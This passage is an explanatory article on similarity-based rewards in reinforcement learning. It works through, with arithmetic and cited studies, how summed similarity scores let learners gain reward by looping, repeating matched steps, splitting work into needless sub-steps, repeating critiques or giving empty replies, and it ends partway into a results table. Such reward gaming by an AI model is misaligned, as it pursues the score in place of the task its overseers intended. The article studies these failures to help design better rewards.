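# Rewarding similarity to demonstrations, and why the reward can grow without progress

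## Demonstrations, similarity and reward: the background

A similarity reward is a training signal that measures how closely a learning system's text or behaviour resembles a demonstration, which is a recorded example of a task done well. The demonstration may be a worked solution to a mathematics problem, a list of commands or a video of a robot arm at work. Engineers use such rewards where success is hard to check or too rare to learn from. However, a learner can resemble the demonstration without succeeding at the task. For example, it may keep collecting reward by repeating one step from the demonstration while making no further progress. How far this happens depends on the exact rule for the reward, and describing these rules requires some terms from reinforcement learning.

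### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent or learner, acts in an environment and receives numbers, the rewards, that rate what it did. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, sets out the standard terms. The learner's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a choice of action. For a language model the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at the task. The return adds up the rewards along the trajectory,

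G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 at the start if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route is slightly better. At γ = 0 only the next reward would count.

Training changes the policy to increase the expected return, which is its only measure of quality. It will therefore make a high-return trajectory more likely even if that trajectory does not complete the task.

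### When the learner never succeeds

The most natural reward for many tasks is sparse, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, given at the end of the attempt. Such a reward is hard to earn without doing the task, but it is useless to a learner that never succeeds. The usual training methods sample some attempts and then shift the policy towards those that earned more, which they can't do if every attempt earns 0.

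Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this case with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a given endpoint. The model never found a correct path, and neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor three more elaborate methods meant to help with hard problems raised its success rate above zero. One of these methods, VinePPO, restarts the model several times from the middle of an attempt and scores each reasoning step by the change in success rate across it. When every restart fails, the success rate is zero both before and after the step, so the step's score is zero. Another method takes the success rates from a second model. They supplied second models that could solve about 65% and 85% of the problems, and at least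 half of the steps then received a non-zero score. The learner still solved nothing, and its answers often decayed into repeated characters or words.

Mixing in easier graphs with five branches of five nodes did work, but graphs with two branches of five nodes or five branches of two did not help. The experiment shows that a signal at every step is not enough if the signal is a poor guide for the particular learner. It does not test similarity rewards, because Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately ruled out training on worked solutions.

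Demonstrations are appealing because they can provide a learning signal before the learner succeeds. Even a hopeless attempt resembles the demonstration to some degree, and one failed attempt will usually resemble it more than another. The comparison can take very little computation. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, compare the learner's step with the expert's using a string-matching routine from Python's standard library, with no second model to train. The method also does not need many examples. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, consider cases with as little as one demonstration, where direct imitation can be brittle.

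### Two uses of a demonstration

Direct imitation is the older use. Roboticists know it as behaviour cloning, and people who train language models as supervised fine-tuning. The trainer adjusts the model so that each demonstrated token, or action, becomes more probable given what came before it. For a prompt x and a demonstration y₁ … yₘ, training minimises

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁).

Every token in this sum comes from the demonstration, and the learner supplies only the probabilities. L reaches its best value, zero, when the learner gives the demonstrated text a probability of one.

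Supervised imitation also has faults. Murphy points out that a policy trained on the situations an expert encounters may do badly in the different situations its own errors lead to. It can also overfit when the demonstrations are few, long and difficult. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard questions with worked solutions, and it became worse at competition mathematics. But the learner cannot raise its score by repeating itself, because its own output doesn't count toward the score.

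With a similarity reward, the learner first writes or acts, and the trainer then scores how closely the result matches a reference, which is a fixed text or sequence of steps. The reference is usually a demonstration, but it can be another attempt that succeeded. Because the score depends on what the learner produced, the learner can change its total score by taking different steps, taking more steps, or repeating a step.

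How far the reward can grow without progress depends on what it covers. Deng and colleagues split a solution of N steps into N − 1 exercises. In each exercise, the model sees the expert's earlier steps, reasons in private and writes one next step. Only that step is scored for similarity. The score lies between 0 and 1, or is −1 if the format is wrong, and the exercise has no later steps where the model could earn it again. If the learner instead carries out the whole task itself and receives a similarity score at every step, the scores add up.

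Similarity can mean several things:

- shared strings: the proportion of the two texts that falls in matching stretches;
- shared word sequences: how many runs of one, two or more words occur in both texts, as in the classic scores for machine translation;
- embeddings: a neural network turns each text or image into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists;
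- a pair-scoring model, or cross-encoder, which takes both texts at once and outputs a single number for how well they match;
- distance between states: how far a robot's position, say, is from a position in the demonstration.

A trainer can also learn the similarity measure. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a classifier that uses chosen features to separate expert responses from the model's own. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's score for how expert-like a response is, and the trainer can refit the classifier as the model's responses change.

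### Judging attempts against one another

A reward still has to become a change in the policy. Much recent work on language models does this through the group-relative advantage. An advantage measures how much better something turned out than a baseline, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, takes the baseline from a group of attempts at the same task, often eight of them. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, and the group has mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, then

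Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that any group with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of size G contains both successes and failures is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ (*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For groups of eight, that is 99% when p is one half, about 8% when p is one in a hundred, and under 1% when p is one in a thousand, so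 most groups contribute nothing when success is rare.

A similarity reward makes the rewards of failed attempts differ again. But because the advantage formula divides by the group's own spread, the absolute size of the differences doesn't affect the result. Suppose eight attempts fail and similarity is the only reward, with seven scoring 0.30 and one scoring 0.31. The attempt scoring 0.31 has an advantage of +2.65, exactly what a single success among seven failures would have under a sparse reward. A 0.01 difference in similarity, whatever its cause, therefore pushes the policy as hard as a solved task. Deng and colleagues discard groups whose rewards vary by less than a threshold, which removes the most extreme cases.

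GRPO also gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, object that two nearly identical steps from different attempts can then receive opposite signals, only because one attempt went wrong later. They build on GiGPO, which adds a second comparison between individual steps. It finds the points where different attempts reached the same state and compares the actions taken there.

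### A household task

Xu and colleagues tested their method partly in ALFWorld, a simulated household that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, introduced. The agent types short commands and reads short replies. One of the six types of task is to heat an object and put it somewhere, and a simplified task of this type makes a convenient example for comparing reward rules. The goal is a hot apple on the table, and the reference has five steps:

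1. go to fridge
2. take apple
3. go to microwave
4. heat apple
5. put apple on table

The commands are close to those in a transcript that *StateAct* (2024) uses as a prompt, but in that transcript the hot apple ends up in the fridge. The example leaves out opening the fridge door and walking to the table. Task progress means a change in the kitchen's state that brings the goal closer, such as the apple being in hand or hot. The first walk to the fridge also counts as progress, since the apple is there.

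A repeated step is one that the learner has already taken in the same attempt and that matches the same part of the reference. For example, a learner might go to the fridge, leave without the apple, go to the microwave, and return to the fridge. Both arrivals at the fridge match step 1, although the apple has not moved. Every match to the same step after the first is a repeated match. Real agents also repeat steps at length. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) reproduces an ALFWorld transcript in which the agent arrives at a desk and examines it over and over, getting the same list of objects each time, before it picks up the pencil it was there for.

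Some repetition is necessary, however. A learner that has put the apple down in the wrong place must take it again, and another of ALFWorld's task types involves placing two objects, which requires the same commands twice. *DeLoop* (2026) allows for this with the narrower notion of a loop, defined as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation.

A templated step follows a pattern of words that nearly all attempts share, good or bad. "Go to cabinet" differs from "go to fridge" by one word, and ALFWorld's replies also come from templates, so arriving at either place produces a sentence of the form "On the …, you see …". Going from one kitchen cupboard to another therefore resembles steps 1 and 3 of the reference quite closely, but doesn't bring the apple any nearer to the microwave. Such steps are hard to avoid. *ARLArena* (2026) shows an opening turn in which the available commands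 are "go to" followed by a piece of kitchen furniture, "inventory" and "look". Xu and colleagues report that templated navigation dominates the early steps of failed attempts, and that successful attempts share most of it.

A retried step is a command that the learner issues again after it has failed. For example, the learner types "heat apple" while still standing at the fridge, ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens", and the learner types "heat apple" again. The command is identical to step 4 of the demonstration, but the apple is still cold. If the reward compares only commands, the failed step is a perfect match. If it also compares replies, the failed step no longer matches, because the reply in the demonstration confirms that the apple has been heated. Shridhar and colleagues saw retries in their own first agent. The reply to a failed command contains no useful feedback, so an agent that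 always picks its most probable command tends to repeat the same wrong one. They therefore had their agent generate alternatives after each failure.

Agents repeat themselves even without a similarity reward. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two trained agents over the same 128 ALFWorld episodes. The first, trained with GiGPO, succeeded in 89.1% of them, with a location-revisit rate of 31.5% and a duplicate-observation rate of 16.7%. The second, which was also penalised during training for repeated uninformative actions, succeeded in 95.3%, with rates of 18.9% and 8.7%. Even a fairly competent agent therefore repeats itself often enough for a similarity reward to reinforce the behaviour, if the reward is given for each match separately.

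## Why repeated matches add up to a high reward

The simplest way to reward similarity over a whole task is to compare each of the learner's steps with every step of the reference and pay the best score. If xₜ is the learner's step at time t and y₁ … yₘ are the steps of the reference, the reward is

rₜ = maxⱼ sim(xₜ, yⱼ),

where sim lies between 0 and 1. The rule keeps no record of which reference steps the learner has already matched, so a repeated match adds as much to the return as the first. Xu and colleagues decline to reward raw similarity for this reason: over a long attempt, repeated observations, templated navigation and retries all score highly without any new progress.

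### What a loop earns

Suppose a learner gets the hot apple onto the table in five steps and scores 0.95 for each, a little under 1 because its kitchen differs slightly from the one in the demonstration. Without discounting, it earns 4.75, and the episode ends. Another learner leaves the apple in the fridge and walks back and forth between the fridge and the counter. Both walking commands closely resemble step 1 of the demonstration, so suppose each walk scores 0.8. Six walks earn 4.8, more than the completed task, and twenty earn 16.

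Discounting shrinks the later rewards, but not by enough. Xu and colleagues let an ALFWorld episode run for up to 50 steps. With γ = 0.95, fifty walks earn

0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 14.8,

while the completed task earns about 4.3. An obvious remedy is a bonus for success. The bonus arrives with the fifth reward, where the discount is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, so it must exceed (14.77 − 4.30) / 0.8145 ≈ 12.9 to make completion worth more than the loop. That is more than thirteen times the highest reward for any single step.

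In general, let the loop score s per step for T steps, and let honest completion score h per step for n steps and end with a bonus B. The loop has the higher return when

s(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) > h(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ⁻¹B.

Without discounting, this condition becomes sT > hn + B. The required bonus therefore grows with the time limit and with γ. For the fifty walks, the required bonus is 28.0 at γ = 0.99 and 35.25 at γ = 1. Without a bonus or a time limit, the walks earn the higher return at any γ above about 0.69.

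Even a bonus that beats the endless loop may not make the learner finish promptly, because the learner can loop first and finish later. If completing the task at once is worth V, then looping for k steps first is worth s(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏV. For any delay, looping first is worth more whenever V is below s/(1 − γ), which is 16 here. The bonus must exceed 14.4 to remove the incentive to wait. With a bonus of 13, finishing at once is worth 14.9, but 45 walks followed by completion are worth 15.9. At γ = 1 no bonus is large enough, since the learner loses nothing by collecting it late.

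A bonus also does nothing for the learner that most needs a similarity reward, the one that never succeeds.

### Averaging the scores

Dividing the total by the number of steps removes the direct reward for length. The walks to the counter now earn 0.8 and the completed task earns 0.95, so the completed task ranks higher, as it should. But another loop can still score higher than both. If the reward compares only commands, a learner that types "go to fridge" fifty times matches step 1 perfectly every time, so its average is 1.0.

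An extra step raises the average score if it scores above the current average. A failed attempt with four steps at 0.95 and a mistake at 0.2 averages 0.8. Adding fifteen exact repeats of step 1, each scoring 1.0, raises the average to 0.95, the same as the completed task's, and a sixteenth raises it higher.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw a version of this when training a model to solve mathematics problems. They used a process reward model, which judges every step of a solution as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole. One of their reward rules was

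r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y,

where k of the n steps are correct and y is 1 if the overall verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. The learner responded by splitting its work into needless sub-steps, which raised the average. To see the gain, take a wrong solution with three correct steps out of five, which earns 0.24. If the learner cuts the three correct steps into eighteen, it earns 0.36 for the same mathematics. The scores measure correctness and not similarity, but the arithmetic is the same.

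*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a more direct case, in which a model is rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. When similarity was measured by recall, the share of the human points that the model covers, the model produced far too many critiques, and the training reward rose while benchmark performance fell. The researchers then tried other measures, including F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the similarity reward rose while the reward for correct final judgements fell.

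Repetition can raise F1 if each copy of a matching critique counts as another match. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes one of them plus one that is wrong. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model states the matching point nine times, precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64, although the model has made no new point. To prevent this, the researchers told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

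### Ranking attempts within a group

Group-relative training does not correct the problem, because it ranks attempts by the same inflated totals. Suppose seven of eight attempts complete the task and earn 4.75 each, while the eighth loops, making twenty walks, and earns 16. The loop's advantage is +2.65 and each success's is −0.38, so training makes the loop more probable and the successes less probable. A bonus of more than 11.25 for completing the task would reverse the order in this group. In a group without a success, no attempt receives the bonus and the longest loop ranks first. Once all eight attempts follow the same loop for the same number of steps, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group gives the learner no signal to leave the loop.

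Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested the effect of summing step scores. They also trained models on mathematics with a process reward model, and they subtracted a baseline computed from the other attempts at the same problem. When they summed the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the average benchmark score had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for matching the correct answer on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. In an example they analyse, summing favours steps that discuss the problem, which score well, over steps towards solving it, which may contain errors.

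They then replaced the sum with the minimum, so that an attempt's reward was the score of its worst step. Training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the benchmark average reached 49.3, or 53.3 with the added correct answers. This is good evidence that summation was the main cause of the early collapse, since the same model scored the steps in both conditions. The evidence about repeated matches is less direct, because the learner was producing more of a favoured kind of step, not necessarily repeating the same one.

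The minimum can also give a high reward without progress. In the kitchen, it gives 0.95 to the completed task and 0.8 to the walks, but 1.0 to the learner that types "go to fridge" fifty times. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that, at step 270 of training without correct answers, a model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and these replies received high scores.

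### The sign of the reward

Every score so far has been positive, so each additional step has increased the total reward. Many rewards in robot learning are negative distances, so every step lowers the total. Subtracting 1 from each similarity score in the kitchen has the same effect. The completed task then receives −0.25 and fifty walks receive −10, so the loop no longer gives the higher reward.

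However, the learner now gains by ending the episode early. A clumsy learner that scores 0.6 per step and needs ten steps to finish would earn a total of −4. If it can end the episode with its first action, for instance by breaking something, it loses at most 1. A skilled learner would still earn more by finishing the task, but the learner isn't yet skilled early in training.

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an attempt with L steps. If all attempts have the same length, their returns shift equally and their ranking doesn't change. If attempts can end at different times, a positive constant favors longer attempts and a negative one favors shorter attempts. Ending an episode is in effect entering a state that gives zero reward forever, which is worse than continuing if all other rewards are positive and better if they are negative.

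The reward could instead continue after the task is complete. If the finished kitchen keeps matching step 5 at 0.95 until the fiftieth step, completing the task earns a discounted total of 17.5 at γ = 0.95, more than the 14.8 from walking. But repeating an exact match at 1.0 earns 18.5, so this change removes the penalty for finishing without removing the reward for repeated matches.

### How imitation learning met the problem

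Roboticists encountered both effects in adversarial imitation learning, where the reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the expert from the learner. The discriminator outputs D, the probability that a given action in a given state came from the expert. Two common formulas for the reward were −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so they rank actions the same way, but they have opposite effects on the length of an episode.

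Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how the positive version rewards loops, a behaviour which, as they note, the literature on reward shaping had described in 1999. In their example the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. Even if the backward move earns nothing, the detour pays unless

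r(1→2) < (1 − γ²)/γ × r(2→goal).

At γ = 0.99, the first move, from 1 to 2, would have to earn less than about 2% of what the last move earns, but a fully trained discriminator gives it about 63%. This ratio follows from the values of D. The first move makes up half of both the expert's moves and the learner's, so D = 1/2. The last move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3.

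Their experiments showed that the sign of the reward can help as well as harm. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, they fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for every action, which made the reward a positive constant with no information about the expert. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behaviour cloning. Some of the apparent success of imitation on such tasks may therefore come from rewarding the robot for staying upright.

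The same positive reward failed on tasks that end when the goal is reached. A simulated robot arm had to touch one of three blocks or push one block next to another, with 600 human demonstrations to learn from. It learned neither task when the end of the episode got no special treatment. When Kostrikov and colleagues treated the end of the episode as a separate state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, the arm learned quickly from the demonstrations.

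In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) showed that a better discriminator would not remove the loops. They assumed a perfect discriminator, which gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. The learner follows the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one. For a path of p steps, it gives up the last reward, γᵖ⁻¹R, and gains γᵖR/(1 − γ²). The loop is at least as good when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ ≥ 0.618, for any path length. Most discount factors used in practice are far above that.

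They proposed the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for the others. With a perfect discriminator the wrong action now costs R, and the right action that follows repays slightly less than R, so the loop never beats finishing. They compared the options in five small grid worlds, using 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. Their success rates were:

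| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, log 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the end state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

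With the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit, as the accumulation argument predicts. With the constant negative reward, the learner solved Empty without any demonstrations, since reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode there. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts as a success, so a learner that ends episodes as fast as it can succeeds about as often as it would by chance. The learned end reward also did badly there, because it does not distinguish good endings from bad ones. However, that row comes from Jena and colleagues' own reimplementation with a different training algorithm, so it is not a clean test of the original method. The neutral reward's advantage over the negative one is clearest in DistShift, and in GoToDoor it is within the noise of 60 test runs.

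The neutral reward is not neutral in every situation either. Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined the same formula in an earlier method. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the learner tends to end episodes early. The argument about loops also holds only if the wrong action scores below zero. In the kitchen, that action is walking away from the fridge, and a text comparison that gives it a high positive score does not prevent the loop. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) still presents the choice of sign as dependent on the task. A penalty per step suits a task where the learner must reach a goal quickly, but it hinders a learner that has to discover how to stay in good states.

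### Repetition without accumulation: the Echo Trap

Learners can also become repetitive when repetition isn't rewarded. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small language models on simple games and a shopping task, and named one recurring failure the Echo Trap. In one game, the model chooses between two slot-machine arms, Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time. Before training, the model gave varied reasons based on what the two names might symbolise. After 150 training steps, it wrote nearly the same sentence every time, saying it would choose Dragon. Dragon gives the higher reward on average, so the choice was sound even though the reasoning had become formulaic.

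Wang and colleagues' experiments did not use a similarity reward. Their slot-machine game has a single choice, so reward cannot accumulate. In Frozen Lake, where the model crosses slippery ice, it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues suggest that training amplified phrases that happened to appear in rewarded attempts. As attempts become more alike, so do their rewards, and comparing them gives less information. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread of rewards fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the half of the starting positions with the widest spread of rewards prevented the collapse.

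*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, describes a related failure called template collapse, in which the reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the problem. The proposed cause is again a lack of spread. When the spread is low, the task has little influence on the update, but the terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its output varied still act equally strongly on every problem. Dropping problems with a low spread raised the best success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9% with one common training algorithm, but made almost no difference with another.

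Accumulation and the Echo Trap should have different effects. If accumulation is the cause, the return rises while the success rate falls, attempts get longer where their length can vary, and the repeated steps are ones that score well. The critique-writing model fits this pattern, because its responses became excessively long and its similarity reward rose as its judgements got worse. In the Echo Trap, the average reward stalls or falls, and the text tends to get shorter. In the slot-machine game, for example, the reasoning went from 66 tokens to about 18 over 200 steps. A low spread of rewards does not distinguish the two, since learners that have all settled into the same loop also earn the same return.

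Changing the reward rule is a stronger test of whether summing rewards causes repetition. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), an agent searched a simulation for dangerous situations around a mobile robot and earned reward for risk at every moment. It learned to create medium-risk situations repeatedly. Ending episodes in which it lingered near the robot without a collision reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. When the researchers rewarded only the highest risk reached in an episode instead of the sum, they found no further cases of the behaviour, and the agent caused more collisions and more varied ones. The agent and its task were the same, so the sum was very probably the cause.

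The equivalent test for a similarity reward is to reward each reference step only once and leave the rest of the training unchanged. If the repetition stops, accumulation was responsible. If it continues, but removing problems whose rewards vary little stops it, the Echo Trap is the better explanation. The inequality also allows a more precise test. With γ = 0.95, a learner that has experienced both the fridge loop and success should stop delaying once the bonus passes about 14.4, and that threshold should move when the experimenter changes γ or the loop's score.

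## Comparing one answer or one step with its reference

A similarity reward can accumulate only if the learner collects it many times in one attempt. Two methods for training language models avoid this by making a single comparison. One compares a finished answer with a reference answer, and the other compares one step with the step an expert took at the same point. Both score the match by comparing strings.

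### The matching score

Python's *difflib*, a module in the programming language's standard library, contains the string-matching routine that Deng and colleagues use. The routine finds the longest stretch of characters that two texts share. It then searches the remaining text to the left of that stretch, and the remaining text to the right, in the same way until nothing more matches. If M is the total length of all the matching stretches and T is the combined length of the two texts, the similarity is

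R = 2M / T.

Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. As a rule of thumb, a score above 0.6 means a close match.

Suppose the reference is "heat apple", which has 10 characters including the space, and the learner writes "heat the apple", which has 14. The longest stretch they share is "apple" with the space before it, which is 6 characters. To the left of that stretch, the reference has "heat" and the learner has "heat the", so the 4 characters of "heat" also match. So M = 10, T = 24 and R = 20/24 ≈ 0.83. If the learner writes "cool apple" instead, only the 6 characters match, and R = 12/20 = 0.6.

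Now suppose the learner writes the whole reference k times. If the reference has L characters, the learner's text has kL, so T = (k + 1)L. The matching stretches can't overlap, so each character of the reference can match only once and M = L. The score is therefore

R = 2L / ((k + 1)L) = 2 / (k + 1).

Repetition within a single comparison lowers the reward. One copy of the reference scores 1, two copies score 0.67, three score 0.5 and nineteen score 0.1. The formula is a form of F1, where precision is M divided by the learner's length and recall is M divided by the reference's length. With k copies, recall stays at 1 but precision falls to 1/k. The critique-writing model could raise its F1 by repeating a point because each copy could count as a new match, but this routine doesn't count extra copies as matches.

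Extra text can still pay if it matches something new. If the learner adds n characters, and m of them match parts of the reference that nothing had matched before, the score rises when

(2M + 2m) / (T + n) > 2M / T, or m/n > R/2.

Adding text to an answer that scores 0.9 raises the score only if more than 45% of the added characters match the reference. For an answer that scores 0.2, the threshold is 10%, so a poor answer may benefit from guesses that happen to share some letters with the reference. The score cannot exceed 1, however much the learner adds.

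The routine's score can also depend on which text comes first. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, while comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5, because the routine settles ties by taking the earliest match in the first text and doesn't look for the best overall set of matches. By default, in sequences of 200 elements or more, the routine treats an element as junk if its repeats make up more than 1% of the sequence. Junk elements count toward the score only when they adjoin a match on a rarer element. Most letters are that common in ordinary English, so a character-by-character comparison of long texts can score lower than the formula suggests. Trainers can switch this rule off.

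### Similarity to the developers' patch

Open-source software provides a large supply of references. When someone reports a fault in a project, a developer may propose a change to the code, known as a patch, which the project merges if its maintainers approve. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used such public records to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The model read the report and the contents of the relevant files, reasoned about the problem and wrote a patch. Its reward was

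- the similarity between its patch and the merged patch, from 0 to 1, if the patch had a valid format;
- −1 if it did not.

Training lasted 1,600 steps and never ran the code. It also used no text from proprietary models, while the other open models in Wei and colleagues' comparison were all trained partly on outputs from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The model solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked. This was the best result reported at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Although training did not involve running code, the system got this result by generating 500 patches for each issue, running generated tests to rank them and submitting the top-ranked one. With 20 patches per issue, it solved 33.6%.

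A simpler experiment is more informative about the reward. Wei and colleagues gave each model the files it needed to change and allowed it one patch. They also trained a variant with an exact-match reward, which gave 1 for a patch identical to the developers' and 0 for any other patch in a valid format.

| Training | Valid format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.2% | 5.4% |
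| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Exact-match reward | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Graded similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The average exact-match reward was still about zero at the end of training, so the model hardly ever reproduced a developer's patch. The penalty for a bad format must have provided nearly all of the signal, yet the exact-match variant rose from 5.4% to 29.0%. Most of the improvement over the starting model therefore probably came from learning to write a valid patch. The remaining 5.8 points are a better estimate of what graded similarity contributed. That difference is 29 issues out of 500, about twice the standard error if the two results are treated as independent, though there was only one training run of each kind. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn something from a graded score that it can't learn from an exact match.

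Group-relative training helps explain why format has such a strong effect. Suppose four of eight attempts score 0.4 and four score 0.5. Their advantages are −1 and +1. If one of the weaker attempts has a bad format and scores −1 instead, its advantage is −2.63, while the others have advantages of +0.26 and +0.47. The difference in advantage between scoring 0.4 and 0.5 falls from 2 to about 0.2. While bad formats are common, the update therefore depends mostly on format, and similarity matters more once they become rare.

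The same caution applies to the model's gains outside software. Its score on the MATH problem set rose from 63.2 to 73.7 under strict marking, which accepted only one answer format. Under lenient marking, which also accepted a second format, the starting model scored 70.9 and the trained model still scored 73.7, so the improvement was closer to 3 points than 10. The supervised model fell to 54.0 under strict marking but scored 71.7 under lenient marking. Its training data also included synthetic code edits and general conversation, so the difference between the two trained models can't be attributed to the training method alone.

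### Correct patches that look different

An obvious objection to this reward is that an incorrect patch can resemble the developers' patch more closely than a correct one does. Suppose the merged patch contains the line `if n >= 10:`. One learner writes `if n <= 10:`, which reverses the condition. Ten of the eleven characters match, so it scores 0.91. Another learner writes `if 10 <= n:`, which means the same as the developers' line. It scores 0.55, or 0.64 if the two texts are compared in the opposite order. If both attempts were in the same group, training would favour the incorrect one.

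Wei and colleagues accept part of this objection, listing as a limitation that the reward compares text rather than meaning, which may keep the model from exploring equivalent solutions. They argue that real patches vary too much for exact matching, and that a graded score can give credit for a partly correct patch. The comparison with exact matching supports them. But exact matching accepts even fewer alternative solutions than graded similarity does, so the experiment doesn't show how similarity would compare with running the code.

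A better reply is that the model trained only on resemblance solved more of the benchmark's issues than the exact-match variant did. Resemblance to the developers' patch must therefore have been a useful guide on average, even though it can mislead in a particular case. It could still limit a stronger model, which would find more correct solutions that the developers had not thought of. Wei and colleagues planned to add code execution to their method.

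Running tests answers the objection, because any patch that works can pass. It also creates problems. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents a full training process for interactive agents, describes several of them. Each attempt requires a copy of the software in the right state, and running and evaluating it takes substantial resources. Some tests are flaky, meaning they can give different results for the same code, which adds noise to the reward. The reward usually comes only after a long series of actions, so it is hard to tell which actions helped.

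*SWE-RM* (2025) adds that tests taken from real projects are often too specific, and that some have nothing to do with the reported issue. A correct patch may then fail because it differs from what the original developers wrote, which is much the same reason it may get a low similarity score. A pass-or-fail result also can't distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one. *SWE-RM* instead trains a reward model to give a whole attempt a graded score without running it. The reward no longer depends on one reference patch, but it is only as good as the model's judgement.

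### Scoring only the next step

A patch is a single answer, but many tasks take a series of steps. Deng and colleagues turn these tasks into exercises in which the model sees the expert's earlier steps and writes the next one, which they grade with the same matching score. For mathematics, they used solutions to 1,000 questions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, as the expert solutions. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, put the solutions into numbered steps with short titles, and discarded any that did not fit the format.

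In the kitchen task, the five-step demonstration gives four exercises, because the method sets none for the last step. In the third exercise, the learner sees "go to fridge" and "take apple", and the reference is "go to microwave". An exact answer scores 1. If the learner writes "go to fridge", the shared opening and two other letters match, so M = 8, T = 27 and R = 0.59. Under the rule that rewards the best match anywhere in the demonstration, the same answer would have scored 1, because "go to fridge" is an earlier step. The learner also can't get a full score by writing both actions, since "go to fridge, go to microwave" scores 0.68.

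Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, and tested it on four sets of competition-level mathematics problems. The first three columns below give the percentage of correct answers over 32 samples per problem, and the Minerva Math column is based on one answer per problem. The reported average also includes single-answer results for the first three sets.

| Training | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Minerva Math | Reported average |
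|---|---|---|---|---|---|
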